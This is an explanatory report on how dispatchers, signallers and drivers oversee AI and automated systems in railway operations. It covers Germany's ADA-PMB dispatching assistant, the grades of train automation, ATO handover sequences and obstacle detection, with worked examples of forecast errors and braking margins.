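# Human oversight and operator responsibility when AI supports railway operations

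## What does AI do on a railway, and which people work with it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) in railway operations is software that helps run trains. In control centres, it forecasts delays and suggests which late train should go first. On locomotives and beside the line, it searches camera and radar data for people and objects on the track. These programs are learned components, which means they get their behaviour from large numbers of examples through machine learning.

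Most railway automation is rule-based. Interlockings, automatic brakes and the software that drives many metro trains follow fixed rules that engineers wrote. Components trained on data are newer, and railways have so far used them mostly to advise a person who remains responsible for the result. Who that person is depends on the stage of the journey.

### One train, from timetable to arrival

Planners set each train's timetable. The control centre's traffic management system is software that shows the running plan and where each train is in relation to the others. When trains run late, a dispatcher decides which go first, which to reroute and which to cancel. A signaller then sets the routes and authorises the movements.

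Some railways separate these two jobs. In the Netherlands, a "network controller" replans and cancels trains, while "traffic controllers" set routes and talk to drivers (Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026, *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report*). On Sweden's Iron Ore Line, which the same report covers in detail, one control-centre role seems to combine both.

The Swedish account comes from a researcher who rode with the crew of a passenger train in service, and drivers checked the result. Drivers control these trains by hand, under rule-based protection. The driver powers up the train, tests the brakes and the radio, walks along both sides looking for leaks and loose equipment, and reads the temporary speed restrictions. The control centre sets the route remotely. The driver confirms the signal by eye, accelerates, and then lets the speed drift between an upper and a lower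 limit to save energy, while watching signals, points, level crossings and instruments. At stations the driver releases the doors on the platform side and checks that nobody is in danger before leaving. At the terminus the driver applies the parking brake, cuts the traction power and looks through the train for people and damage.

Two pieces of equipment help these people prevent collisions. One is the interlocking, which prevents "the accidental setting up of conflicting routes", according to *Interlocking* (2016), a glossary entry from Network Rail, Britain's main track operator. Global Railway Review's *Signal boxes explained in modern rail* says the system checks that the points are set correctly, the track section is empty and the level crossings are secure before a signal can clear. An interlocking can do this without a computer. Bloomberg's *Century-Old Signals Hold Back Advance of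 AI Trains in Germany* describes an 1899 installation at Mühldorf am Inn that used levers, cranks and wires to rule out dangerous combinations until Deutsche Bahn replaced it at the end of 2025. Nearly a fifth of the company's interlockings are still mechanical.

The other is train protection, which brakes a train that goes faster or farther than it is permitted to. The European Train Control System (ETCS) is the common European version, though Germany had it on only 683 of more than 33,000 kilometres at the end of 2025.

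Suppose a dispatcher, or a program advising one, sends two trains to the same platform at the same time. The signaller requests both routes, and the interlocking allows one and blocks the other. If the second driver then misses the stop signal, train protection applies the brakes. Passengers are delayed by a few minutes. These safeguards work the same way whether the mistake came from a person or from software, which is probably a large part of why railways can try out learned dispatching software on busy lines.

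### What the safety equipment does not catch

An interlocking keeps trains apart, but it has no information about a fallen tree or a person walking along the line. On ordinary railways the driver deals with such hazards. On the Swedish line the driver must brake at once, call the control centre and give the position. The centre stops other traffic, cuts the power if necessary and confirms when the train may go on.

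Wrong data can also pass through a system undetected. DB InfraGO's *TAF/TAP TSI-Dialog* (2026), a presentation by the company that runs Germany's main network, reports a growing number of incorrect train records, such as a length of 10 metres for a train weighing 850 tonnes. The company was worried about the harm to dispatching and forecasts. For example, a program that used the 10-metre figure without checking it might propose holding the train in a siding far too short for it. The interlocking would grant the route because the route is free, and the tail of the train would then block the main line. Someone who knows freight trains would spot the error immediately if they looked at the figure.

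During degraded working, when equipment has failed, staff keep trains moving by authorising movements in speech or writing. A Swedish driver may pass a stop signal once the control centre has given clearance, and must confirm that they have understood a safety order before moving under it. Such orders are routine. DB InfraGO (2026) reports that in April 2026 German staff still issued 51% of their formal orders to drivers on written forms and the other 49% digitally.

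A collision near Urda in Spain on 28 October 2026 happened during degraded working, after the line's rule-based train protection system, LZB, had failed. Sur in English's *Double failure revealed in Toledo train disaster* (2026) reports that trains stopped and the control centre then let traffic resume under a fallback signalling system. Twenty-two minutes after the fault, one high-speed train ran into the back of another that was standing still. Investigators' preliminary estimate of the impact speed was 160 to 200 km/h, and the death toll at that point was 69, according to Sur in English's *Spain train crash first official report* (2026). The investigators refer to a "chain of faults, instructions and actions" and have left every hypothesis about the cause open.

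Sur in English's *Urda rail investigation reveals third train continued on opposite track* (2026) reports that on the same morning the control room also gave the driver of a different train an incorrect order to resume normal running, and that the driver noticed the mistake and insisted on going more slowly. With the protection switched off, catching such a mistake depended on one person's attention.

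### The four grades of automation

Automatic train operation (ATO) is software that accelerates, coasts and brakes a train within the limits that train protection sets. Railways describe how much of the work it does with a scale called the grade of automation (GoA). EUG's *ERTMS/ATO Operational Principles* (2023), a document by the ERTMS Users Group of European railways, defines a grade by how it apportions responsibility for each function between staff and equipment. In simplified form:

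| Grade | Staff on the train | Who drives between stops | Who guards against people and objects on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoA1 | Driver | Driver, under train protection | Driver |
| GoA2 | Driver | ATO | Driver |
| GoA3 | Attendant, no driver | ATO | ATO and other technical systems |
| GoA4 | None | ATO | ATO and other technical systems |

At all four grades, the interlocking and ETCS keep the route, the distance between trains and the speed safe. EUG says ATO itself "is not a safety critical system", and other equipment must meet any safety requirement that arises from it. The same train may run at different grades on different parts of a line, and if a member of staff starts driving a GoA4 train, the grade drops to GoA2 or GoA1.

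Critics of the scale include Niels Brandenburger, a human factors expert at the German Aerospace Center. In a paper for the EU Agency for Railways (ERA), part of a series on myths about automation, he argues that scales of this kind show machines taking over human tasks one after another until no person is left. He thinks this is misleading for main-line railways. He expects that software will probably outdo drivers at routine driving when full train protection is in place, but that the last 20 to 30 percent of the job will be much harder, when protection is unavailable, faults are difficult to diagnose, objects are poorly detected, the weather is bad or football crowds force doors. For those situations he wants automation that detects its own limits and calls a person for help, so that people and machines each do what they do best.

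EUG's own table partly supports this criticism. Its GoA4 column lists no people and assigns even degraded and emergency situations to ATO and an unspecified "external system", where Brandenburger would put a human in a control room. However, EUG presents its GoA3 and GoA4 entries as work in progress, and many of its entries for lower grades share a function between driver and machine.

Brandenburger adds that the human job may not get steadily easier or smaller as the grade of automation rises. His doctoral research suggested that staff at GoA3 and GoA4 had a more balanced workload and less fatigue than drivers at GoA2. This evidence is early. His chart mixes observed and hypothesised effects and has no performance figure for GoA3, and projects were only beginning to try remote control on real lines when he wrote.

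### Which parts are learned

The first two grades of automation do not require machine learning. A GoA2 train can drive itself on rule-based automation alone. Machine learning is needed when there is no driver in the cab, because ATO then depends on an on-board perception system, as EUG's *Automatic Train Operation* points out. Rules for recognising a child or a branch in a camera image are very hard to write, so engineers use machine learning instead.

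The difference matters to whoever oversees the system. If rule-based automation brakes unexpectedly, an engineer can find the rule that caused it and a driver can learn when to expect it. A learned obstacle detector has no such rule. Its makers can report how often it was right on test images, but fog on the line may look different from anything in those images. Most research on how railway staff cope with automation has studied rule-based systems, so applying its findings to learned ones requires further argument.

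Learned components in service or on trial in 2025 and 2026 include these:

- A German dispatching assistant, ADA-PMB, is in service in four regions with dense traffic. Trackopedia's *DB InfraGO deploys AI-based scheduling assistant ADA-PMB* describes a mixture of mathematical optimisation, rules of thumb and machine learning that only advises.
- Software in service along China's high-speed lines analyses video and radar to find people and objects on the track. Railways had connected 56,000 cameras and handled almost 310,000 valid alarms by April 2026, according to a regulator's statement in 安 (2026), in *人工智能+铁路应用场景，国家铁路局有新动作*.
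- Israel Railways has installed a detection system for drivers on its locomotives and agreed to a one-month pilot of a version for shunting yards, says the manufacturer, Rail Vision (2026).
- Cameras on a Swedish passenger train recognise wild animals, and the system scares them off with sound. The second phase of that trial began in April 2026, as Telepolis' *Sztuczna inteligencja na torach. Nowy system odstrasza zwierzęta* reports.
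- India is developing TRI-Netra, which combines cameras, radar or lidar (laser ranging) and AI to help drivers see in fog, according to Asianet Newsable's *Indian Railways boosts safety, efficiency with advanced AI/ML systems*.

Nearly all of this information comes from the railways and manufacturers themselves, and little of it covers failures. The Chinese figure, for instance, counts only valid alarms. A signaller would also need to know the number of false alarms and missed intruders to judge how far to trust the next alarm.

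### Where the person stands

ADA-PMB advises the dispatcher, and nothing happens until the dispatcher acts, so a bad proposal can do damage only if the dispatcher carries it out. A GoA2 driver supervises software that acts, so the train carries on if the driver does nothing. A remote operator stands by as a fallback. *Automation in Railway*, a study of changing staff roles, describes this as a new job at GoA3 and GoA4, in which someone in a control room drives the train remotely after a disruption. That person may have had no contact with the train before being called.

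The same device can put a driver in more than one of these positions. An obstacle detection system that Siemens Mobility supplied for a year-long trial on the Berlin S-Bahn, announced in July 2024, chooses between warning the driver and braking, according to Railway Gazette's *Obstacle detection technology testing on the Berlin S-Bahn*. When it warns, the driver gets advice. When it brakes, the driver is watching a machine act. (Railway Gazette mentions laser sensors, an infrared camera and a digital map, and leaves open whether the detector itself is learned.)

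Researchers have named the typical error in each position. Automation bias means accepting a system's recommendation instead of checking the evidence oneself, as when a dispatcher approves a new train order without looking at the connections it breaks. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants, and so missing its failures. A driver who seldom checks a nearly perfect system is not necessarily complacent, because this may be a sensible use of attention.

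Writers on railways often don't distinguish complacency from automation bias. Dressler and colleagues describe drivers becoming complacent and developing automation bias as a single process, and Dror and Yeo (2021), in *Automation Myth Busting Series*, count both unchecked instructions and unnoticed errors as automation bias. The distinction is useful because a dispatcher can read every proposal attentively and still defer to a bad one.

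The vigilance decrement is the decline in people's ability to detect rare events as they spend longer monitoring. It can occur without misplaced trust, so even a driver who thoroughly distrusts the software can still miss something in the second hour. Takeover is the whole sequence in which a person notices a problem, understands it and gains effective control. A measurement that starts when the alarm sounds, or stops when a hand reaches the lever, covers only part of that sequence.

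### Three meanings of "responsible"

When a railway says that the driver or dispatcher "remains responsible", it may mean that the task is theirs, as watching the track is the driver's task at GoA2. The grades of automation cover only this sense of responsibility. The word can also mean accountability, which is the duty to answer to an employer or a regulator for how one did the task, and which may lead to retraining or the loss of a licence. It can also mean legal liability, which is decided by courts that can order a person or a company to pay damages or can punish them.

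These can fall on different parties. A driver may have had the task and followed every instruction, and the company may still owe compensation. Official accident reports rarely settle the matter, and in Britain they are not meant to. *Insights from Railway Professionals* (Hunter, McDermid and Burton, 2025) quotes the national investigation branch as saying that establishing blame or liability is not part of its purpose. The paper's interviews with eight British railway professionals also show how the task can stay with a driver who is taking orders. The drivers' handbook lets a driver override a signaller or guard with "good enough reason", which is roughly what the driver in Spain did.

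Brandenburger warns against having a machine carry out an action while a person keeps legal responsibility for it. He writes that action and responsibility should go together wherever possible. GoA2 is already hard to reconcile with that principle. Dressler and colleagues report a Dutch simulator study of rule-based ATO in which a few of the seven train drivers asked for a display showing what the software was about to do, such as brake, reasoning that they would still be responsible for the train.

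## What does an AI dispatching assistant decide, and what is left to the dispatcher?

ADA-PMB, the German dispatching assistant, calculates which train should go first and on which track, and the dispatcher decides whether to act on the result. The dispatcher usually has minutes to think, while a GoA2 driver may have seconds. How much the dispatcher can do in that time depends on which choices the program has already fixed and how much of the calculation appears on the screen.

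ADA-PMB's predecessor resolved conflicts between two trains at a time, using rules that operating staff had helped to write. Richta, Rittner and Große (2022), in *Automatische Dispositionsunterstützung mit ADA-PMB*, report that a year-long field test in 2011 and 2012 showed it to be useful, though the company never put it into regular service for dispatching. Resolving a conflict between two trains can create a new one with a third train further along the line, so ADA-PMB considers all the trains in its area together.

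Dispatchers on the Berlin S-Bahn, the city's suburban railway, first tried the program with live traffic in 2020. That pilot had ended by September 2025, according to slides by Richta (2025), who heads the team that develops the program. Trackopedia reports that in 2026 it runs around Frankfurt, between Stuttgart and Plochingen, between Munich and Lindau, and on lines in North Rhine-Westphalia. DB InfraGO plans to add other regions in 2027.

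### From train positions to a recommendation

Each calculation starts from a snapshot of the traffic. *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (Zieger and Richta, 2025) lists the data that the control centres supply: a detailed track map with every signal and stopping point, current closures, the timetable, the latest reported train positions and the routes that interlockings have already set. The program uses this data to work out which routes and speeds are possible for each train. In the paper's simple example, one stretch between two signals has ten speed profiles, since a train may run through at full speed, brake to a stop, start again from rest, and so on.

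The next step is mathematical optimisation. The program writes the whole situation as variables and inequalities, then searches for the values that minimise the total delay at the trains' scheduled customer stops, weighted by each train's priority. The main variables are the trains' routes, speed profiles and order. The inequalities exclude impossible running times and plans in which two trains need the same track at once.

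A commercial solver has 60 seconds to search, which may be too short to find the best plan. It also calculates a bound, a value that no plan can beat. If the best plan so far causes 100 minutes of delay and the solver has proved that no plan can cause less than 92, the gap is 8 percent. ADA-PMB would use this plan because it accepts gaps of up to 10 percent. If the gap is wider, it discards the result and the dispatcher gets nothing new from that run. Zieger and Richta's example of a quality target is that at least 90 percent of runs at peak times should meet this limit. Up to one peak run in ten could then fail, probably when there are many conflicts and the dispatcher most needs help.

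The time limit also restricts how far ahead the program can calculate. Twenty minutes is often enough, though single-track lines with passing places far apart need more. DB InfraGO divides the network into areas small enough to calculate within the limit and runs a separate copy of the program for each.

Finally, the program compares the plan with what has happened during the calculation and turns the plan into recommendations, such as having one train overtake another, changing the order in which two trains merge, or moving a train to another track. It issues new recommendations every minute.

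### What is learned

Machine learning only helps speed up the search. The solver accepts hints, which are guesses about where a good plan may lie. Traffic changes little from one run to the next, so the developers' rules of thumb first pick out the parts of the previous plan that still hold and supply them as hints. If a train's old plan is no use, a learned component predicts a speed profile. The developers trained it on earlier traffic situations and the optimiser's plans for them.

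The solver can discard a hint. A bad hint makes the search take longer, and the dispatcher may get a slightly worse plan or no plan that minute. It does not change the criteria for a good plan, and the inequalities still rule out impossible plans. Richta puts the performance gain at up to about 10 percent. Her team also tested a learned component that predicted whether two trains should swap places, which is much closer to the dispatcher's decision. It brought no significant improvement, and the team does not use it.

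A dispatcher at Frankfurt who trusts or distrusts ADA-PMB is judging software that relies almost entirely on optimisation. The program is therefore weak evidence about how people work with learned software, even though its owner markets it as AI.

DB InfraGO had a legal reason to keep machine learning out of the program's core, because as network operator it must treat all train companies alike. Richta and colleagues argue that every dispatching decision must therefore be objectively traceable, which rules out most machine learning because nobody can fully explain its results. By contrast, an outsider can inspect an optimiser's written objective and constraints. Richta (2025), in *Potenzial von KI im Bahnbetrieb*, reports that the company disclosed the program's workings to the Federal Network Agency (BNetzA), the regulator legally required to check that the tool is neutral between train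 companies. Neutrality does not guarantee good recommendations, because a program could pass the check with recommendations that are equally poor for every company.

### From the screen to the signal

Recommendations appear as tiles in a window beside the traffic management system, with the most urgent at the top. Each tile shows the location, the trains and their delays, the proposed action, and the time left to arrange it.

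The dispatcher (*Zugdisponent*) has to find the same trains in the traffic management system, judge whether the proposal makes sense and then phone the signaller (*Fahrdienstleiter*). Digitale Schiene Deutschland (2025), the German railway's digitalisation programme, points out that no automatic link connects the dispatching system to the signal boxes, so staff enter each measure separately in both. The company built the assistant for very stressful situations with many conflicts at once, but Zieger and Richta concede that because of this procedure staff do not carry out some recommendations, especially in those situations.

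Dispatchers can rate a recommendation thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The rating is voluntary and anonymous, which probably encourages frankness. But developers can't tell from a thumbs-down alone whether the recommendation was wrong, came too late or merely annoyed a busy dispatcher.

On most lines, the dispatcher accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the signaller checks that it is safe and carries it out. On some stretches, no dispatcher is monitoring the traffic. Richta reports that signallers between Munich and Lindau were the first to use ADA-PMB directly on such stretches, and that this use grew during the summer of 2025. There, the signaller judges both whether a change is worth making and whether it is safe.

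DB InfraGO wants to build the recommendations into the traffic management system by the end of 2027. In the design that Zieger and Richta describe, a warning symbol marks the conflict. The dispatcher clicks on it, sees the proposed solution and accepts or rejects it. An accepted proposal goes to the signaller, who can also accept or reject it, and the two need to talk only if they disagree. This should save a lot of time, and good recommendations would be less likely to go unused. But the dispatcher would no longer routinely explain the change to the signaller, who may know something about the station that the dispatcher does not.

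A dispatcher may refuse a recommendation for reasons the model does not take into account. ADA-PMB does not consider whether two journeys need the same vehicles or crew, partly because DB InfraGO lacks the data. It might recommend delaying a train whose driver is due to take out another train ten minutes later. A dispatcher who has heard about this from the train company can refuse the recommendation.

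### What the published figures measure

DB InfraGO has published its own staff's figures on how often trains follow the recommendations and how much time they gain. The team that manages bottlenecks around Frankfurt examined recommendations about which train should go first where lines merge. Trains ran in the recommended order 7,183 times and in a different order 3,048 times, so they followed the recommendation about 70 percent of the time. Those that did gained an average of 100 seconds against the timetable compared with those that did not. The effect varied widely by location and was largest at Hanau West and weak at Frankfurt's main station.

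Deutsche Bahn's *KI in der Disposition für eine modernere Bahn* (March 2024) contains the same two results. The pilots between Munich and Lindau and in North Rhine-Westphalia began later, so the measurement probably predates them.

The 70 percent describes what the trains did, so a dispatcher who never looked at the window and chose the same order from experience would count as having followed the recommendation. The figure also doesn't distinguish a dispatcher who wrongly rejected good advice from one who caught a bad proposal. An acceptance rate of 95 percent might be worse than 70 if the extra agreement came from people who had stopped checking.

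The 100-second figure has a different problem, which is that the two groups of cases probably differed in ways unrelated to the recommendation. If dispatchers tend to leave the window alone when a lot is going wrong, as Zieger and Richta's account suggests, then trains in the second group would do worse even if the recommendations were worthless. The tool may well save time, and Deutsche Bahn describes the dispatchers' feedback as mainly positive. But dispatchers' own choices determined which group each case fell into, so the figure doesn't show how much delay the tool prevented.

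### An invented example: should the express overtake?

Consider an invented case, far simpler than anything ADA-PMB handles. A freight train is about to enter a section of line that it will take 24 minutes to cross. An express is due to enter 5 minutes later and needs only 15 minutes. Trains must stay at least 3 minutes apart, and the freight train can wait in a loop before the section.

If the freight train goes first, it leaves the section at minute 24. The express enters at minute 5 and could have left at minute 20, but now it cannot leave before minute 27, so it loses 7 minutes. If the express goes first, the freight train cannot start until minute 8 and loses 8 minutes.

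If every minute of delay counts equally, the program recommends keeping the order, which causes 7 minutes of delay, compared with 8 for overtaking. If the railway counts express minutes double, the weighted total is 14 for keeping the order and 8 for overtaking, so the program recommends overtaking. The choice of weights therefore reverses the recommendation before any dispatcher sees it.

Suppose the express will arrive at minute 11, 6 minutes later than forecast. If it follows the freight train, it will lose only 1 minute, which adds a penalty of 2. If the freight train waits for it, the freight train cannot start until minute 14.

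| Decision | Cost if the forecast is right | Cost if the express is 6 minutes later |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the order | 14 (express loses 7 minutes, counted double) | 2 (express loses 1 minute, counted double) |
| Let the express overtake | 8 (freight train loses 8 minutes) | 14 (freight train loses 14 minutes) |

A much smaller forecast error would have been enough to make overtaking the wrong choice. Each extra minute that the express is late adds 1 to the penalty for overtaking and takes 2 off the penalty for keeping the order. The two options are equal when the express is 2 minutes later than forecast, and keeping the order is better if it is any later.

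A tile with both trains' current delays and an instruction to overtake would show none of this. To catch the bad forecast, the dispatcher would need to see the express's assumed arrival time, where and when it last reported its position, and the 2-minute margin. Showing only the two costs might even mislead the dispatcher, because the gap between 8 and 14 looks large.

The dispatcher also needs this information early. Suppose the dispatcher holds the freight train, learns after *t* minutes when the express will really arrive, and releases the freight train at once. The freight train has lost *t* minutes and the express will lose *t* + 1, which counts double, so the total weighted delay is 3*t* + 2. This is less than 14 only if *t* is less than 4. Nobody expected the express before minute 5, so a dispatcher who waits to see whether it turns up will learn too late to get the total below 14.

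ADA-PMB recalculates every minute, so a new position report would often reverse its recommendation in time. The difficult case is a delay that is not yet in the data. For example, the express may be standing at its last station with a jammed door that the driver knows about, but the dispatcher won't know unless someone has called.

Deutsche Bahn's passenger forecasts, which use machine learning and are separate from ADA-PMB, give some idea of how unreliable predicted arrival times can be. They often keep changing while the train is on its way, according to dpa-AFX's *Bahn setzt auf KI für schnellere Infos bei Verspätungen* (2026). According to a paper of the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, the company aims for a forecast quality of more than 74 percent for late trains by December 2026.

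ADA-PMB can also use wrong forecasts at the boundaries between its areas. In an example from Zieger and Richta, the recommendation for one area swaps the order of two trains, but the plan for the next area still uses the ordinary forecast, which has them in the old order. That plan then makes a third train wait much too long. Passing results between the areas helps, though their plans may take several runs to agree.

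An experienced dispatcher might sense that something is wrong without these figures. Deutsche Bahn lists the loss of expertise through demographic change as a problem in dispatching, and Richta reports that ADA-PMB supports both new and experienced staff. New staff probably have the most to gain from it, but they are also the least likely to recognise a bad recommendation. The experiments covered later address how often controllers in general recognise one.

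### Two other ways to divide the work

Deutsche Bahn has a separate assistant for S-Bahn services, KI Dispo, in which machine learning produces the recommendation itself. Its users work for the train company and manage that company's own services, so it does not have to arbitrate between competitors. The developers trained it by deep reinforcement learning, in which the program tried actions in a simulated railway, received feedback on the results and came to favour actions that had worked well.

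The dispatcher keeps full authority and can preview the likely consequences of a recommendation before deciding. Deutsche Bahn's *Artificial intelligence at DB* compares this to fast-forwarding a video clip. The same page says the tool recovers "up to eight minutes" of delay in Stuttgart, but this is the company's own figure and a maximum, so the typical saving may be much smaller. The company has also been introducing the tool in Munich and the Rhine-Main region.

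This kind of preview would help with part of the overtaking problem, since the dispatcher could watch the freight train waiting. It would help less with the bad forecast, because the preview seems to come from the same simulation as the recommendation. If the simulation has the express arriving at minute 5, the preview will show a smooth overtaking at minute 5.

RTARS, a rescheduling system from researchers in China, lets a dispatcher propose changes to the original timetable or to one that the computer has already adjusted. The program converts the proposal into changes to its mathematical model and calculates a new timetable, which the dispatcher can keep revising until satisfied. Newswise describes RTARS as a demonstration system that the researchers have put to use at the Beijing Railway Administration. Its report gives no figures for delay or workload and does not mention any machine-learning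 component.

In the overtaking example, a dispatcher with such a system could presumably move the express back by 6 minutes and ask for a new plan. The current version of ADA-PMB can't do this, so a dispatcher who doubts the forecast has to work out the alternative alone. But repeated revisions take time, so they would suit a disruption that will last all afternoon better than a freight train that has to leave within four minutes.

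### When a wrong recommendation becomes dangerous

Both answers in the overtaking example were safe, because the interlocking and train protection would have kept the trains apart whichever went first. ADA-PMB can read which routes are set but cannot set one. Its ordinary failures make trains wait unnecessarily, which is expensive and annoying but rarely more serious than that.

This holds only for dangers that the interlocking can detect. If ADA-PMB recommended a different track for a train with an unusually wide load, the interlocking would grant the route as long as the track was free, even though the load might strike a platform. If maintenance staff were working on a track and nobody had entered the closure, the program would treat the track as open, and the interlocking might have no record of the closure either. Richta warns in the second part of *Potenzial von KI im Bahnbetrieb* (2025)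 that wrong or incomplete data almost inevitably produce wrong results, and that automatic checks usually catch only some of the errors. In such cases, the signaller's safety check may be the last safeguard against an accident.

Degraded working removes more of the protection. Signallers then have to issue a separate order for every train, and Germany may need up to 500,000 orders a year at the current rate of faults, according to Deutsche Bahn's *Faktenblatt Digitaler Befehl* (2026). If a dispatcher accepts a recommendation to swap two trains then, the signaller may have to cancel one order, write another and make sure neither driver is still following the old one. A driver who misunderstands could enter a track that another train is using, with no equipment to stop them. The 6 points that overtaking saved in the example, even with a perfect forecast, would be a small benefit compared with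 that risk.

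## What does the driver still do when the train drives itself?

At GoA2, the driver starts the automatic driving, watches the track and takes over when the software stops. The software accelerates, coasts and brakes. The train keeps moving unless the driver intervenes, so what the driver must watch for and what the cab display shows matter a great deal.

Europe's standard system is called ATO over ETCS because the software may drive only where ETCS is protecting the train. The common specifications became part of EU rules in 2023, after which railways could start buying compatible equipment, according to Europe's Rail, the EU's research partnership with the rail industry.

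### From the timetable to the brakes

The trackside part of ATO sends each train two kinds of data by radio. ERA's *SUBSET 125* (2023), the technical specification for GoA2, calls them segment profiles and journey profiles. Segment profiles describe the fixed railway, including gradients, curves, tunnels and speed limits. The journey profile lists the segments the train will run over, its times at stations, which side the doors should open on, and temporary conditions such as slippery rails.

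The on-board software then calculates the speeds that use the least energy while keeping to the timetable, the highest speed at which ETCS will not intervene, and the braking for the next stop. It uses these results to command the motors and brakes, and keeps updating the commands as the train moves.

ETCS supervises ATO's driving separately and can apply the emergency brake, which ATO cannot command. ERA's glossary *SUBSET 023* (2023) defines automatic driving mode as one in which ATO replaces the driver at the traction and brake controls while ETCS still gives "full protection against overspeed and overrun".

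Before leaving a station, the driver checks that passengers have finished boarding and that nothing is in front of the train, then selects "ATO Engage". ATO disengages at every station stop, so the driver repeats this check each time. But ATO stays engaged when the train stops at a signal, and it starts the train by itself when ETCS receives permission to proceed (EUG, *ERTMS/ATO Operational Scenarios*, 2023). Someone may have walked onto the track while the train was waiting, so the driver still has to remember to look, without a button press as a reminder.

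The driver can always brake, which ends automatic driving. If the driver pushes the lever towards traction, the software ignores the command and a warning sounds.

### Where machine learning comes in

None of this requires machine learning. The software can calculate speeds from braking models, gradients and written rules, so ATO over ETCS is mostly rule-based automation. However, ERA leaves the speed algorithm to the supplier, who could use a learned component.

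Researchers have trained speed controllers by reinforcement learning, mostly in simulators, with higher scores for arriving on time or saving energy. Because a high score does not guarantee safe behaviour in every situation, engineers can add a safety filter, which is a rule-based check on each command. In its simplest form, the filter allows a command only if

*v*² / 2*b* ≤ *d*,

where *v* is the speed the train would reach, *b* is the braking rate it can rely on, and *d* is the distance left to the stopping limit. If the command fails the test, the filter makes the train brake instead. (A real filter would also allow for the time the brakes take to build up.)

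Such a filter can prevent an overrun even if the learned part outputs an absurd command, but it does not make the driving predictable. The controller might brake early on one approach and late on a similar one, both within the limit, which would make it hard for a driver to learn what normal behaviour looks like.

Obstacle detection depends much more on machine learning. Engineers label people, vehicles and other objects in camera, radar or laser recordings, and a neural network's internal values are adjusted until its outputs match the labels. On the train, the network gives each possible object a score. If the score passes a chosen threshold, the system works out whether the object is in the train's path, which requires accurate positioning and a map of the tracks. *Who is Responsible for What?* (Saager, Kruse and Naumann, 2024) describes Sensors4Rail, a project that combined sensors, train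 location and a digital map on a Hamburg S-Bahn test vehicle. Its 15-month test phase supplied data for later systems.

Choosing the threshold is difficult because the network examines so many images. Suppose a detector examines ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour, and raises a false alarm on one in a million. One train would then have a false alarm about every 28 hours, and a fleet of 100 running trains would have one about every 17 minutes. Engineers could require five suspicious images in a row, which would delay the response by about half a second, or 22 metres at 160 km/h. But this helps only with errors that vary from image to image, and fog that hides a person in one image will probably hide them in the next.

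A GoA2 train doesn't need any of this equipment. EUG's *ERTMS/ATO Operational Requirements* (2023) requires a connection to obstacle detection at GoA3 and GoA4 but leaves it optional at GoA1 and GoA2. Without a detector, ATO will drive into a fallen tree at the planned speed unless the driver brakes.

### What changes for a driver on the Iron Ore Line

Dressler and colleagues compared what drivers on Sweden's Iron Ore Line do today, when they control their trains by hand, with what drivers would probably do under Grade of Automation 2 (GoA2). The automatic train operation (ATO) system in their analysis is rule-based.

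| Work | Driving by hand | With ATO at GoA2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating, holding speed and ordinary braking | Driver | ATO |
| Stopping at stations | Driver | ATO, with the driver supervising |
| Adjusting speed after a timetable change | Driver | ATO, using new data from the control centre |
| Watching the track and instruments | Driver | Driver, who must also watch the ATO |
| Dealing with an unexpected event | Driver, already in control | Driver, after taking control back |
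| Engaging and disengaging ATO | No such task | Driver |

Much of the job outside driving remains. Someone still has to walk along the train looking for leaks and talk to the control centre about a person on the track. The driver also switches off the main power or lowers the pantograph, the arm that collects current, before a section without electricity, unless the train has equipment that does this automatically.

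Dressler and colleagues predict that drivers will make fewer decisions but carry more responsibility for the rare ones that affect safety. They list fatigue, boredom, loss of skill and slow reactions as risks. These predictions are based on observation of today's manual operation and on earlier research. The researchers have not yet validated them but propose doing so through expert workshops or field observation.

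One prediction is that drivers will concentrate more on the ATO and ETCS than on the track while the train drives itself between stations. If so, they will look outside less, even though EUG still makes them responsible for collisions with people and obstacles at GoA2, just as at GoA1.

The analysis also describes automation slightly more capable than the standard requires. In one place, ATO detects an obstacle and alerts the driver, which depends on the optional equipment. In another, emergency braking follows if the driver fails to take over, whereas ERA specifies the service brake. Differences like these could mislead a railway that used the analysis to write its training course.

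### When the software hands the train back

ATO hands control back when it can no longer meet its operating conditions. It may have no valid data for the next part of the route, or the data may disagree with the track, or the train may enter an area where the control centre has inhibited automatic driving. ERA's specification then sets this sequence:

1. The display shows "ATO Disengaging" and a warning sounds. The software stops applying traction but otherwise follows its last speed plan.
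2. For five seconds, the driver can take over by braking or by selecting "ATO Disengage". If the missing condition returns in that time, automatic driving resumes without any action from the driver.
3. After five seconds without either, the software applies the full service brake, the strongest braking short of an emergency application.
4. The braking continues until the driver responds or the train stops.

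At 160 km/h a train travels about 220 metres in those five seconds, a little less if it is slowing. The design sensibly stops the train if the driver is absent or asleep, but it protects less well against a driver who responds without understanding what has happened. In EUG's version of the sequence, the driver acknowledges the change and "assumes responsibility for the train". The driver can do this with one press, even while still trying to work out what went wrong.

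Some handovers are foreseeable. For example, ATO must disengage when the display shows an unprotected level crossing, and the driver then drives the train over it manually.

If ETCS leaves automatic driving mode, ATO disengages immediately, with no five-second transition. If the ATO fails, a warning sounds for five seconds and the driver follows the procedures of the supplier and the train company. In EUG's scenarios, the failed ATO brakes the train until the driver takes over, but ERA's list of active functions includes no braking commands in the failure state. A railway would need to find out what its own trains do, since a driver trained to expect automatic braking might wait for it. ETCS would still enforce its limits while the driver waited.

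The driver may get no warning of the hazard that most needs a driver. When a tree lies across the line and the train has no obstacle detector, every operating condition is still met and nothing triggers the ATO to disengage. The sequence starts only when the driver sees the tree. The specification doesn't cover how quickly people can do that after a long spell of monitoring, which has to be measured in experiments.

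### Supervising a plan that the display hides

At GoA1, the same software can advise the driver. The display shows a target speed, when to coast, and the distance to the next change. ERA requires the display to remove this information once ATO is driving. The driver still sees the ATO's status, the distance to the next stop and the estimated arrival time, but no longer sees what the software will do before that stop.

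The driver also loses sound cues. In automatic driving mode, ETCS mutes its overspeed and warning sounds. When the train is braking towards a lower speed or a stop, ETCS also omits the service brake intervention that a manual driver would get, but keeps the emergency brake intervention. These changes let ATO run closer to the limit than a person normally would.

Suppose a train is travelling at 160 km/h towards an 80 km/h restriction. A driver who usually slows at 0.5 metres per second squared would start braking about 1,480 metres before the restriction. Software that slows at 0.7 metres per second squared would start at about 1,060 metres. For the 420 metres in between, or about nine and a half seconds, a driver watching the software cannot tell whether it will still brake in time or has no record of the restriction.

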